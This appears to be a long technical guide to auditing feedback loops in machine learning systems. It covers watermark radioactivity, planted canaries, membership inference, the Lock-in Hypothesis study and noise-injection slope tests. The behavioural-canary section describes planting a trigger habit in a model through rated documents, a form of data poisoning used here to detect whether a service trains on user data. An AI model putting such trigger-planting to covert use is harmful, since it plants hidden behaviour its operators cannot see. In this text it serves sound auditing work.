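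Their software colours each complete response green or red. It returns every green response, but returns a red one only with a set probability, 37 per cent at one setting, and otherwise generates another. If half of all responses would normally be green, about 73 per cent of marked responses will be. In a collection that is 55 per cent green, about 22 per cent of the responses would be marked, since (55 − 50)/(73 − 50) is roughly 0.22.

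For an auditor, this share is often more useful than a judgment on each text. At this setting, the typical error in a standard text-generation test was about 4 percentage points. With 100 essays, the error was about 11 points even with a stronger mark, so an auditor can't detect a small share from a small sample.

### Traces in the next model

An auditor who can examine a model but not its training data may still be able to tell whether it was trained on watermarked text. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if such training leaves a detectable trace in the model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, using two of Meta's open models. Llama-2 wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, with and without a green-word watermark. Sander and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-1 on six mixtures in which the marked share ranged from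 0 to 100 per cent.

To find the trace, they fed marked text to the new model and checked how often it predicted a green word next. For a model available only through a text interface, they scored about 600,000 tokens of its answers instead. The table shows the marked share of training data at which the p-value fell below 1 in 100,000.

| Access to the new model | Tester kept the original outputs | Tester did not keep them |
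|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1% | 5% |
| Text answers only | 1% | 10% |

The easiest case is a company auditing its own chatbot, since it can have full access and keep the outputs. An outside auditor will usually have only text answers. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) improves the test for this second case by concentrating on positions where a separate model is uncertain about the next word, because the trace is strongest there.

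False alarms are a serious risk because a model may repeat green words from the test prompt. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude such repetitions, models that had never been trained on marked text gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model can also trigger a false alarm if its use of language resembles that of the model that wrote the test passages. A chatbot's successor usually resembles it, so the auditor should run the same test on a version of the successor trained without the suspect text.

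Later training weakens the trace. After a second round of fine-tuning on human text, the typical p-value in one of Sander and colleagues' tests rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models trained to reproduce a watermark lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. They also needed many examples to learn watermarks that barely change word choice. Since companies prefer such watermarks, a small amount of commercial chatbot text may be harder to detect than the table suggests.

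A model can also influence its successor without supplying any text, for example when contractors or software use it to score answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark in the scores. On a 100-point scale, the scoring model added 5 points to adequate answers that had a chosen feature, such as double quotation marks or a certain method of solving a problem, and subtracted 5 from those with the alternative. Models trained on these scores picked up the preferences. The paper's test detected all eight marked models and flagged none of 40 controls.

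Ordinary later training did not remove this mark, but training designed to counter it reduced one effect to 1.8 percentage points. The test also required about 100 comparison models. The test suits a company that controls the scoring service, but it would not detect a contractor privately asking an ordinary chatbot for a score.

### Planting canaries

Each canary tests one path into the training set. An auditor can test the path from a help forum by posting unusual sentences there and later checking whether the model predicts them better than it would have without training on them. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses random characters, rare words and false facts as canaries. Data filters are likely to remove random characters, and false facts could mislead readers. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) instead uses a language model to write unique canaries that resemble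 the rest of the data. It recommends adding them to the training run for the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use.

The auditor also needs to know how well the model predicts canaries it has never seen. To measure this, the auditor can write 200 canaries, post a random half and keep the rest secret. If the model predicts the posted half better, posted text is reaching its training data. If it doesn't, the posted canaries may not have reached the training data, or training on them may have had too small an effect to detect.

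Models are especially unlikely to memorize documents used in reinforcement learning, because it rewards responses without training the model to reproduce the documents behind them. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) therefore plants a habit in the model, to try to let an outsider discover whether a service used people's documents in reinforcement learning after promising not to.

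The auditor needs accounts for uploading documents, asking questions about them and rating the answers. The service must also reveal token probabilities, which some services do. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or training data.

Each planted document contains a rare marker. In the accompanying question, the auditor asks the model to add an odd pattern, such as a string of capital letters, if the document contains that marker. The auditor then slightly favours answers with the pattern when rating them. If the company trains on the documents as well as the questions, answers and ratings, the model can learn to connect the marker with the pattern. The auditor later gives the model new documents with and without the marker and compares how likely it is to produce the pattern in each case.

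Chen and colleagues tried this on small models, training 100 for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. They planted canaries in 1 per cent of the examples. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the models trained without the documents, the test correctly flagged 67 per cent of the question-answering models trained with them and 60 per cent of the meeting-summary models. These figures are rough, with an interval of 33 to 77 per cent for question answering. Canaries made of random text did no better than chance.

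A single positive result would be weak evidence against a real company. If one service in ten broke its promise, only about 43 per cent of flagged services would have broken it, given the detection and false-positive rates for question answering. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the markers. An outside auditor wouldn't have such models, but could instead compare the planted markers with similar ones that were never planted.

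The test also depends on how many canaries reach the training set, since the signal almost vanished when they made up 0.1 per cent of the examples. For canaries to make up 1 per cent of a training set of 31,000 examples, 310 would have to remain after the company's filtering, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A service that passes the test may still have a feedback loop, because even the models trained without canaries in this experiment learned from users' questions and ratings.

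### Auditing text without a mark

Much returning text will have neither a watermark nor a canary. Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a text by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, develop this into tests for single documents and whole collections. They divide each document into chunks, score how predictable each chunk is, and combine the scores so that a few telling passages can count heavily. They then compare the document's score with the scores of documents known not to be in the training data.

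Single documents are hard to identify. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test found 15.6 per cent of the scientific papers used to train one model. It found 53.5 per cent of the medical questions and answers used to fine-tune another, probably because fine-tuning affected the model more strongly.

Training is easier to detect for a collection of papers than for a single paper. When a model had trained on half the papers in a collection, the test flagged about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But a list of suspect papers, built to keep false accusations below 10 per cent, included fewer than a tenth of the papers used in training. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a company trained on some of a chatbot's old answers without being able to identify which ones.

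The method requires token probabilities, some documents whose training status is known, and a fair comparison group. When Niu and colleagues used a comparison group with too many long answers, false accusations exceeded the 10 per cent limit in some collections. Feedback loops make the group harder to choose because a chatbot's successor may predict the old chatbot's answers well even if it never trained on them. The best comparison group is answers from the same chatbot and period that engineers randomly kept out of training.

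### From use to changed behaviour

Proving that a model was trained on a text doesn't measure how much the text changed it. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, all six versions of Llama-1 learned entirely from text written by Llama-2, but the trace ranged from absent to overwhelming because the versions differed only in how much of that text was marked. Scoring more text also lowers the p-value without any change in the model, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean the text had a large influence.

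Behavioural canaries measure a change in behaviour, but only in the planted habit. In Chen and colleagues' question-answering models, the marker made the odd pattern about 8 per cent more likely on average. The reward model's preference for the pattern was about six times as strong, measured on its own scale, but most of that preference did not carry over to the final model. Other habits might carry over more or less strongly, so an auditor can't use this ratio to predict how much a chatbot's ordinary answers will shift. Finding that out requires comparing models trained with and without the returned text.

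## Looking for a loop in existing logs

Auditors often start with existing records because the company hasn't run an experiment or because they are outsiders with only a public dataset. Without randomisation, it is hard to separate a model's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. But auditors can use the records to help decide where to look for a loop and which other explanations to check.

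| Pattern in the logs | How a loop could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes when a new model version arrives | The new version learned from the old version's users and reinforces their habits | The release attracts different users |
| Heavy users differ from light users | More exposure to the model has more influence | People who were already different use the model more |
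| Variety falls over successive retrainings | Each model learns from behaviour that earlier models narrowed | People settle into habits |
| Error falls over successive retrainings | People act on predictions, so recorded outcomes move towards them | Engineers improve the model |

### Breaks at release dates

Most influences on users, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually. A new model version can arrive overnight, so a sudden change in users' behaviour on that date is probably related to the release. If the company trains on user data, the release is also when users' past behaviour starts to affect what they see.

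But the release could change users' behaviour without any loop. Publicity may bring in new users, or the company may redesign the app on the same day. People may also write differently to a new model even if it never trained on anything they wrote.

A change in who leaves a record can also look like a change in behaviour. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links reviews of Character AI, a social chatbot app, to the app version available when each review appeared. It compares ratings and language across versions but doesn't track individual users. So if ratings fall after an update, the same people may like the app less, or annoyed users may have become more likely to post a review.

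### A worked case: *The Lock-in Hypothesis*

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to look for a loop between chatbots and their users' ideas. The paper proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. Over time, people would hold a narrower range of ideas with more confidence, even if some were false.

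Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of people who estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes private measurements and reports a belief to the adviser, who combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then passes their excess confidence on to everyone else.

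Each trip around this loop multiplies the confidence carried over from earlier rounds by the product of three numbers: the number of people, the adviser's trust in each person, and each person's trust in the adviser. If this product is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, much as predictions fail to settle when the feedback slope β is above 1. With 100 people, this happens when both trust levels are just slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a summary less as the group behind it grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in.

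Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an adviser. The simulated people started with differing views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, and on every topic their views ended up bunched near one end of the scale. The researchers therefore expected the variety of ideas in real users' messages to fall over time, and to fall faster after each new model version.

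#### Measuring the variety of ideas

They tested this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models to users who agreed to share their data. The version they used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these came from software using the site as a free service.

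A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and clustering software arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main measure, lineage diversity, works as follows:

1. Pick two concepts at random from users' messages.
2. Find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both.
3. Divide the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch.
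4. Average this ratio over all pairs, then calculate diversity = 1 − log(average ratio)/log(tree size).

A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest branch containing each pair had 1,000 concepts, the ratio would be 1,000 and the diversity 0.5.

Unlike a count of different concepts, this measure accounts for how closely related the concepts are. But because it averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few repetitions can lower the score a lot. If one pair in 100 were identical and the rest unrelated, the score in the same tree would be only 0.33. A burst of messages about one news event could therefore lower the score even if everyone's other interests stayed the same.

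The main analysis covers only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues also tried five variations. Two applied lineage diversity to wider sets of concepts, and three used other measures of diversity, such as how evenly the concepts were spread across topics.

#### Looking for a kink

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to look for a sudden change in a trend's slope. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before a version switch and another to those after it, then tested whether the curves' slopes differed at the switch. For example, if diversity fell by 0.01 a month before the switch and 0.03 a month after it, the slope would have changed by −0.02 a month, even if the score did not jump on the day of the switch.

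The dates are when WildChat's site switched versions, which was usually later than OpenAI's release dates. This makes it less likely that publicity around the release caused the change. Data were available for three switches, two within GPT-3.5 and one within GPT-4. GPT-4 had another new version, but its data have a gap of about four months before that version appears.

The design can still find false kinks. If diversity bends smoothly but sharply and the fitted curves are too simple to follow it, they may meet at an angle on almost any date. An auditor can check this by running the same test on dates without a release. If 10 of 50 such dates have kinks as large as the one at the release, that kink isn't unusual. Having many conversations doesn't make up for having few releases, since an unrelated event near one of the three releases would affect thousands of conversations at once.

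#### Mixed results

On the main measure, diversity turned significantly downwards at all three switches. The results for the first GPT-3.5 switch and the GPT-4 switch were broadly similar on the other measures. The later GPT-3.5 switch had a significant effect in only two of the six settings, and in one setting the estimate pointed upwards.

The trends over the whole period were less consistent. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that users may have divided their work differently between the two models over time, but doubt that this explains the opposite trends.

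The total could also have fallen because the mix of users changed, so Qiu and colleagues followed the same heavy users over time and estimated how their diversity changed with each version switch. They allowed for differences between users, a steady trend over time, language, conversation length and several other factors. The estimated effect of a switch was negative in all six settings but statistically significant in only two. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07.

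The six negative estimates are not independent, because the settings reuse many of the same conversations. The regressions also covered only 181 to 272 users, depending on the setting. They tested for a lasting drop at each switch, while the kink design tested for a change in slope, so they support the general idea without confirming the same effect. If a user's diversity fell along a curve, controlling for a linear trend might not remove all of the decline, and the rest could look like an effect of the switches.

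According to a workshop abstract of the same work, the study was "prompted by observations of diversity loss" in ChatGPT usage data. Researchers who form a hypothesis after seeing a pattern need new data to test it properly, because the same kind of data is likely to show the pattern again.

#### The missing link

Qiu and colleagues assume that each new version learned from recent user data, but they had no access to OpenAI's training records, so even a clear kink at every switch would leave that part of the loop unobserved. They acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat's conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter if those conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general.

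That assumption is doubtful. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even among people who used the services on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 per cent of WildChat conversations and 3.5 per cent of Copilot's. Programming made up 14.5 per cent of WildChat's and 5.1 per cent of Copilot's. Copilot's users may differ from ChatGPT's, but WildChat's users don't look like typical chatbot users.

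Even if WildChat were representative, the study would still need evidence that OpenAI used such conversations in training, and that training on them made the new versions narrow users' ideas. An auditor inside the company could look for evidence of their use in data lineage, and test their effect by training models with and without them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence "early-stage" and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They suggest that AI companies run randomised tests.

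There appears to be no published reply or direct replication. But Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied another effect of changing models, in 246 WildChat users who tried GPT-4 after using GPT-3.5. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed in wording from their last requests to GPT-3.5 much more than those last requests differed from one another.

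Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration of an unfamiliar model. The finding doesn't contradict *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, because it concerns wording rather than ideas, and users' choice to switch models rather than an update within one model family. Some of the difference may also be due to the passage of time or a change in users' tasks. But the finding suggests that a change of model can abruptly change users' behaviour without any retraining on their messages.

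### Comparing exposed and unexposed users

If some users receive an update later than others, an auditor can use the later group as a comparison. Suppose variety falls by 6 per cent among users with the new version and by 4 per cent among users who still have the old one. The estimated effect of the update is a fall of 2 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the update, which is more plausible if their trends matched beforehand. Even then, if the company launches first in one country, a school holiday there could produce the same difference.

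Comparing heavy users with light users is less reliable because people choose how much to use a product. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users for up to six months in 2024. People who used it on more days wrote longer sentences and brought more professional and creative tasks. Most of these differences were there from the start, so an auditor who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that using Copilot had changed people.

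Changes across the whole user base were misleading too. Between April and September, the average length of users' sentences rose by about half, but individuals' sentences became only 6 to 10 per cent longer over their time on the service. Information look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of conversations, again mainly because new users had different habits from earlier ones. An auditor can detect this kind of shift in the user base by following the same people over time and comparing users by when they joined.

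Following individuals introduces a different problem, because some leave. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, variety fell with use among heavy users but rose among light users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that light users who found the chatbot less useful stopped using it, which would make those who remained seem to become more varied. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so people who share an office network can look like one user, and someone who changes networks can be counted more than once.

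When a feedback loop runs through retraining, there may be no unexposed group. If a company trains on some users' conversations and releases the resulting model to everyone, even people who never used the previous version receive the new one. Comparing heavy and light users can then suggest whether the model's outputs affect behaviour, but not whether that behaviour affected the next model.

### Shrinking variety

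If each new model learns from behaviour that earlier models narrowed, variety should fall over successive retrainings. But habit alone can also narrow people's behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues separated the tasks in WildChat users' opening messages from how users phrased them. After about five conversations, the average user had settled into only two to four ways of phrasing a request, but kept bringing new types of task, about two for every three conversations. The narrowing of phrasing mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it was not just a result of having more messages to compare.

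Different users' phrasing didn't become more alike, which may help an auditor distinguish habit from a loop. If everyone uses the same retrained chatbot, a loop might make users' phrasing more alike, while habit would make each person more consistent without making them more like other users. The comparison is less useful for a personalised recommender, because a loop could also change each user's behaviour in a different way.

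Users' habits can also change differently on different products. Copilot users tried 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task and topic over their time on the service, while light and moderate users of WildChat tried more. An auditor shouldn't assume that variety would have stayed constant without a loop.

### Shrinking or growing error

A feedback loop can lower a model's prediction error and make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model predicts house prices, sellers ask for the predicted price and buyers pay it. The recorded sale prices will match the predictions even if the predictions are too high, and the next model will learn from those prices.

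Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*, describe how the distribution of a system's errors changes as the system repeatedly learns from data that include its own predictions. Under the conditions of their main theorem, the distribution either collapses to a spike at zero or spreads out without limit.

In the simplest version of the model, each round divides all errors by the same number, a. If a is 1.1, the typical error after ten rounds is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, of its original size. If a is exactly 1, the errors stay the same, and if a is below 1, they grow. In all three cases, a graph of the logarithm of the typical error against the number of rounds is a straight line.

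Veprikov and colleagues call the collapse a positive feedback loop, but "positive" doesn't refer to the sign of β. They tested the model on two artificial datasets of 2,000 items, using three versions of linear regression. Two settings, usage and adherence, controlled the loop. Usage was the probability that a recorded outcome followed the model's prediction. Adherence controlled how much random noise separated that outcome from the prediction, so despite the name, a low value meant that people followed the prediction closely.

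| Usage | Adherence setting | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | They shrank towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | They stayed about the same |
| 1 | 3 | They kept growing |

The middle row matters most for an auditor because the system had a feedback loop, with one outcome in ten following the model's prediction, but the errors barely changed. Steady accuracy is therefore not evidence that a system has no loop.

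Shrinking errors aren't strong evidence of a loop either. Engineers may have added better data, or people whose behaviour was hard to predict may have left. Auditors can learn more by comparing the predictions with outcomes they couldn't have influenced. In the housing example, an auditor could ask surveyors to value a random sample of homes without seeing the model's predictions. If the model's error falls for recorded sales but not for these valuations, a loop becomes more likely.

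Veprikov and colleagues built a loop into their simulations, so the results show that a loop can produce these patterns, but not how often the same patterns appear in systems without one. Suppose errors shrink in 80 per cent of systems with a loop and 60 per cent of those without. An auditor who put the chance of a loop at 50 per cent should raise it to only 57 per cent after seeing errors shrink.

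The results could also differ in a live system. Veprikov and colleagues kept usage and adherence fixed in each simulation run, but they note that real users may change how closely they follow predictions. For instance, if a model's errors grow, people may stop relying on it, which would weaken the loop before the errors spread far.

Even the artificial data matched the theory only partly. The theory predicted one straight line when the same update procedure applied at every step, but some runs produced two straight segments with different slopes. Veprikov and colleagues suggest that the slope may have changed once predictions had replaced all the original data. They also had no clear threshold for deciding when a line was straight enough. Their longest simulations ran for 30,000 steps, while an auditor gets only 12 points a year from a company that retrains monthly.

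## Adding small random changes to live outputs

A model usually gives similar items similar scores, so ordinary logs combine the effect of a score with the effect of the item features that produced it. Engineers can separate the two effects by adding a small random number, called noise, to each score before the system uses it. If the noise affects later scores, the system has a feedback loop.

Wager and colleagues developed this test for systems in which nobody knows what routes a feedback loop might take. If engineers knew every route, they could switch each one off in a small experiment. But in a large company many models use one another's outputs, and it may be unclear how the other products should behave if engineers turned one model off.

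### Why noise reveals a loop

For the classifier that decides whether search results are newsy, the test would work like this:

1. The classifier scores each search result as usual.
2. The software draws a random number for each result, adds it to the score and publishes the total. The random numbers average zero.
3. The software saves the original score and the noise.
4. The next day, the classifier scores the same results again, and the software saves these scores before adding any new noise.
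5. The auditor checks whether results with higher noise received higher scores the next day.

Even without a loop, a report about an earthquake may score highly on both days because people are still reading about the earthquake. The noise came from a random number generator, so it has no such connection with events. Apart from chance, it can be related to the next day's score only if publishing it changed something that the classifier later took as input.

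Ordinary logs usually can't replace the noise. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* for the effect of predictions on outcomes, such as the effect of a predicted risk of default on whether a borrower repays. If a model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, an auditor can't in general tell from the data whether the features or the prediction caused the outcome. Noise solves this by giving similar people different predictions.

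They also found some exceptions. For example, if a model sorts people into classes, an auditor can compare those just above a cut-off with those just below it, who are almost alike but received different predictions. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the auditor has to assume that the effects of the features and the prediction are additive.

The noise test can't show by itself that a loop passes through users. If the software averages each new score with the last published one, for example, the noise will carry over to the next day even if nobody visits the page. To check for this, engineers can add noise to the stored scores of some results while the page keeps using the originals. If the noise still carries over, at least part of the loop doesn't need users.

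Engineers should also add the noise before any system reads the score. If they change only the copy that the results page uses, the test will miss loops through any other system that reads the score.

### Estimating the slope

If the loop is linear with feedback slope β, the noise enters the next prediction like this:

next prediction = baseline + β × (present prediction + noise)

Rearranging separates the part that involves the noise:

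next prediction = (baseline + β × present prediction) + β × noise

The part in brackets is what the next prediction would have been without the noise. The noise is independent of it, so any covariance between the next prediction and the noise comes from the last term. (Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together.) That covariance is β times the variance of the noise, which gives:

estimated β = covariance of next prediction and noise ÷ variance of noise

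β is the slope from an ordinary regression of the next predictions on the noise. The calculation is simplest if the noise has only two values. Suppose the software adds 0.1 to a random half of the scores and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, so the noise differs by 0.2 between the two halves. If the halves' average scores differ by 0.04 the next day, β is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2.

The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its error, is s/(σ√n), where n is the number of cases, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the spread in the next predictions that the present ones don't explain. The error is the average of each case's unexplained part times its noise, divided by the noise variance, σ². These products average zero and have a spread of sσ, so the average of n of them has a spread of sσ/√n, and dividing by σ² gives s/(σ√n).

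An auditor can reduce the number of cases the test needs by estimating each next prediction from the present one and regressing only the difference between the actual and estimated values on the noise. If the auditor instead regressed the next predictions directly on the noise, s would be their whole spread. Reducing s from 3 to 1 means the test needs only a ninth as many cases.

### How many cases the test needs

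If s is 1, σ is 0.1 and n is 100,000, the standard error is 1/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.03. A β of 0.2 would be more than six standard errors from zero and easy to detect, but a β of 0.02 would be smaller than the standard error and too small to detect.

An audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loop at the 5 per cent significance level if the true β is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a β of 0.02 therefore requires a standard error of about 0.007, which takes about two million cases. The table gives the number of cases needed for other slopes, with s still at 1.

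| β to detect | Rise in predictions once the loop settles | Cases needed if σ = 0.1 | Cases needed if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 20,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 78,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 310,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 2 million | 310,000 |

An auditor can use the same formula to work out what a negative result rules out. If the estimate from 100,000 cases is exactly zero and σ is 0.1, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, so the auditor can rule out a linear loop that raises predictions by more than about 7 per cent.

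The effect of a σ of 0.1 on the product depends on the scale of the predictions. The classifier that Wager and colleagues studied used log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50 per cent. Adding 0.1 to a score of 0 raises the probability to 52.5 per cent, and adding 0.25 raises it to 56 per cent.

### Fitting a curve to uneven feedback

A single slope for all items can be small even when the loop is strong for some of them. Suppose a search page features results whose probability is above 50 per cent, and being featured raises a result's next score by 0.3. A small change in score matters only near the cut-off. If a tenth of the results are spread evenly within half a unit of the cut-off, the average slope is only about 0.03.

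Wager and colleagues therefore also estimate a feedback curve, f, which gives the effect of each possible published score on the next one. The auditor fits it in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the next score from the present score before noise. This captures ordinary trends, such as fading interest in old news, along with the average effect of the feedback.
2. Subtract this curve's prediction from each actual next score.
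3. Find the f that best explains the remainders. If a result had a score of 0.2 and received noise of 0.1, its remainder should be f(0.3) minus the average of f over all the noise it might have received, plus random error.

Each result shows how f changes over a short range of scores, and the auditor can join these ranges into one curve by combining results with different scores. Because the method uses only differences, it can't determine the curve's overall height, so Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero. The auditor also has to know where to allow for sudden jumps in the curve. Wager and colleagues had good reason to expect one at a probability of 50 per cent.

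They tried the method on six simulated examples, including one without feedback. With 100,000 pairs of predictions and a σ of 0.25, it recovered the right curve in all six. It was less precise at high scores because the simulations had few of them.

In every example, feedback depended only on the published score and added to the baseline, which may not be true of a live system. Wager and colleagues note that users may respond differently when a search engine promotes a good result than when it promotes a terrible one, and the method would blend these two responses.

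### The pilot study

Wager and colleagues also tried the method on data from a search engine's live classifier. Engineers were about to connect this classifier more closely to other models and worried that this could create harmful loops. However, the pilot used historical logs, so users never saw a score with noise in it.

The dataset had about 100,000 records. The researchers trained the classifier on half of them and used the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, adding noise with a σ of 0.1 in each. They created the feedback with about six rules, each of which raised one of the classifier's inputs by a random amount in the next period if that input was already high and the published score was above 50 per cent.

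These rules broke the method's assumptions, because the feedback depended on the inputs as well as the score. The estimated curve still had about the right shape, although the fit wasn't perfect. The researchers could check this because they knew what each simulated score would have been without feedback. The added feedback was, on average, well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so the method could detect a loop before it became a serious problem.

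The pilot is good evidence that the calculation works on realistic data, but Wager and colleagues did not discover a natural loop, and the pilot could not show how real users would respond to the noise. Ten years later, Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected this kind of loop, so they too tested their detector on feedback they had created. One reason for the lack of examples may be that researchers in this area have mostly had a different aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models perform well on the data they influence.

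### Why the test misses retraining

Wager and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, so their test covers only feedback through the model's input features. An effect that retraining spreads over all items mostly cancels out when the auditor compares high-noise items with low-noise ones.

Hardt's model of retraining shows that the test can greatly underestimate feedback. Suppose that each unit added to a prediction raises the recorded outcome by 0.5, and engineers fit a new model with 100 weights to 100,000 outcomes by least squares. Raising every prediction by one unit would raise all the new model's predictions by 0.5. But noise on a single case changes only one outcome in 100,000, and the new model has too few weights to fit that change. The regression on the noise would give an average slope of 0.5 × 100/100,000, or 0.0005. The test would work better on a recommender that learns separate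 weights for each item.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) examines a similar problem in markets. If a ride-sharing company pays a few drivers more, they will probably work more. If it pays all drivers more, more of them will compete for the same customers, so each driver gains less than the higher rate suggests. Small random changes to individual drivers' pay show only how drivers respond when the rest of the market stays the same.

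Wager and Xu calculate the effect of a general pay rise by combining drivers' responses to small random changes in their own pay with a model of how the total supply of drivers affects each driver. This works because drivers affect one another only through total supply, which the company can measure. When a model is retrained, cases affect one another through all of its weights, so the same correction is much harder.

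Engineers could instead add the noise to the model itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proposes deploying models with randomly chosen weights and regressing the resulting data on those weights. This captures effects shared by all cases, but each deployment provides only one observation. With 100 weights, the regression needs at least 100 deployments, which would take more than eight years at one a month. Most companies will find it more practical to test the retraining path with holdouts and split training data.

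### Slow loops

The basic test compares one day with the next, so it can easily miss a feedback loop that takes weeks to develop. Suppose a classifier uses each result's average click-through rate over the past 30 days, and raising a score by one unit for the whole month would raise the part of its prediction based on that average by 0.3. Raising the score for one day would have a thirtieth of that effect, or 0.01. An auditor would need 900 times as many cases to detect the smaller effect.

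Engineers can make slow loops easier to detect by giving each item the same noise every day for a month or more. The auditor then has to allow for compounding, because each change in the score contributes to the next. Once the scores settle, they will have changed by β/(1 − β) for each unit of noise. If the change per unit is 0.25, β is 0.2.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also detected more loops with their alternating predictions when they kept each pattern in place for longer. But they detected far fewer when sudden changes from other causes happened more often than the pattern switched.

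In experiments, the test raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of runs without a loop, despite a significance level of 1 per cent. Adding independent noise to each item reduces the risk of confusing a loop with outside events, because items with high and low noise are exposed to the same events.

Their test also worked poorly when a second model, handling part of the traffic, had pushed the loop to its resting point and the data had stopped changing. In the linear model, the noise Wager and colleagues add can still reveal a settled loop, because raising a prediction above its resting point raises the next one.

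### Users who see several altered items

A popular result may appear on thousands of pages a day, and the classifier may combine the clicks from all of them into a single rate. If the software draws new noise for each view, the noise will mostly average out. With a σ of 0.1 and 1,000 views, the average noise on a result would typically be about 0.003. The software should therefore draw the noise once for each result and keep it until the classifier makes its next prediction.

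Items on the same page also compete for attention. Suppose noise moves one result above another, and the higher result takes five clicks from the lower one. The regression compares a result that gained five clicks with one that lost five, although the total number of clicks stayed the same. The estimated slope correctly shows that a result gains from outranking its neighbour, but not what would happen if all scores rose together, which would leave the order unchanged.

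To study a general rise, engineers can add the same noise to every item in a group whose items compete with one another but not with items in other groups. Wager and Xu describe advertising experiments that group auctions by keyword, because the auction format for one keyword has little effect on bids for another. Grouping makes most sense where a score has to pass a fixed threshold, for example for an advert to appear on the page.

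Randomising by group makes the effective sample much smaller. In Wager and Xu's example, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. An auditor who used the number of customers as the sample size when calculating the standard error would greatly overstate the test's precision.

### The cost of noise

The standard error depends on the number of cases multiplied by the variance of the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 100,000 cases gives the same precision as noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on 400,000. Companies with plenty of traffic can therefore use noise that hardly any user would notice.

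The shape of the noise also affects how often predictions change by a large amount. If Wager and colleagues' Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 270 of every 100,000 predictions will change by more than 0.3. If large changes are especially harmful, they suggest randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount instead.

They also sketch a way to decide whether noise is worth its cost when the aim is to correct predictions for feedback. Ignoring a linear loop leaves an average squared error of β² × M, where M is the average squared prediction. Correcting for the loop leaves two other errors, one from the imprecise estimate of β and one from the noise itself:

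cost of correcting = (standard error)² × M + σ²

More noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With 100,000 cases, an s of 1 and an M of 4, the total is lowest when σ is about 0.08. Even at that σ, correcting for the loop is worse than ignoring it if β is below about 0.06. This comparison may understate the value of a short test, because the noise stops when the test ends, while an ignored loop continues.

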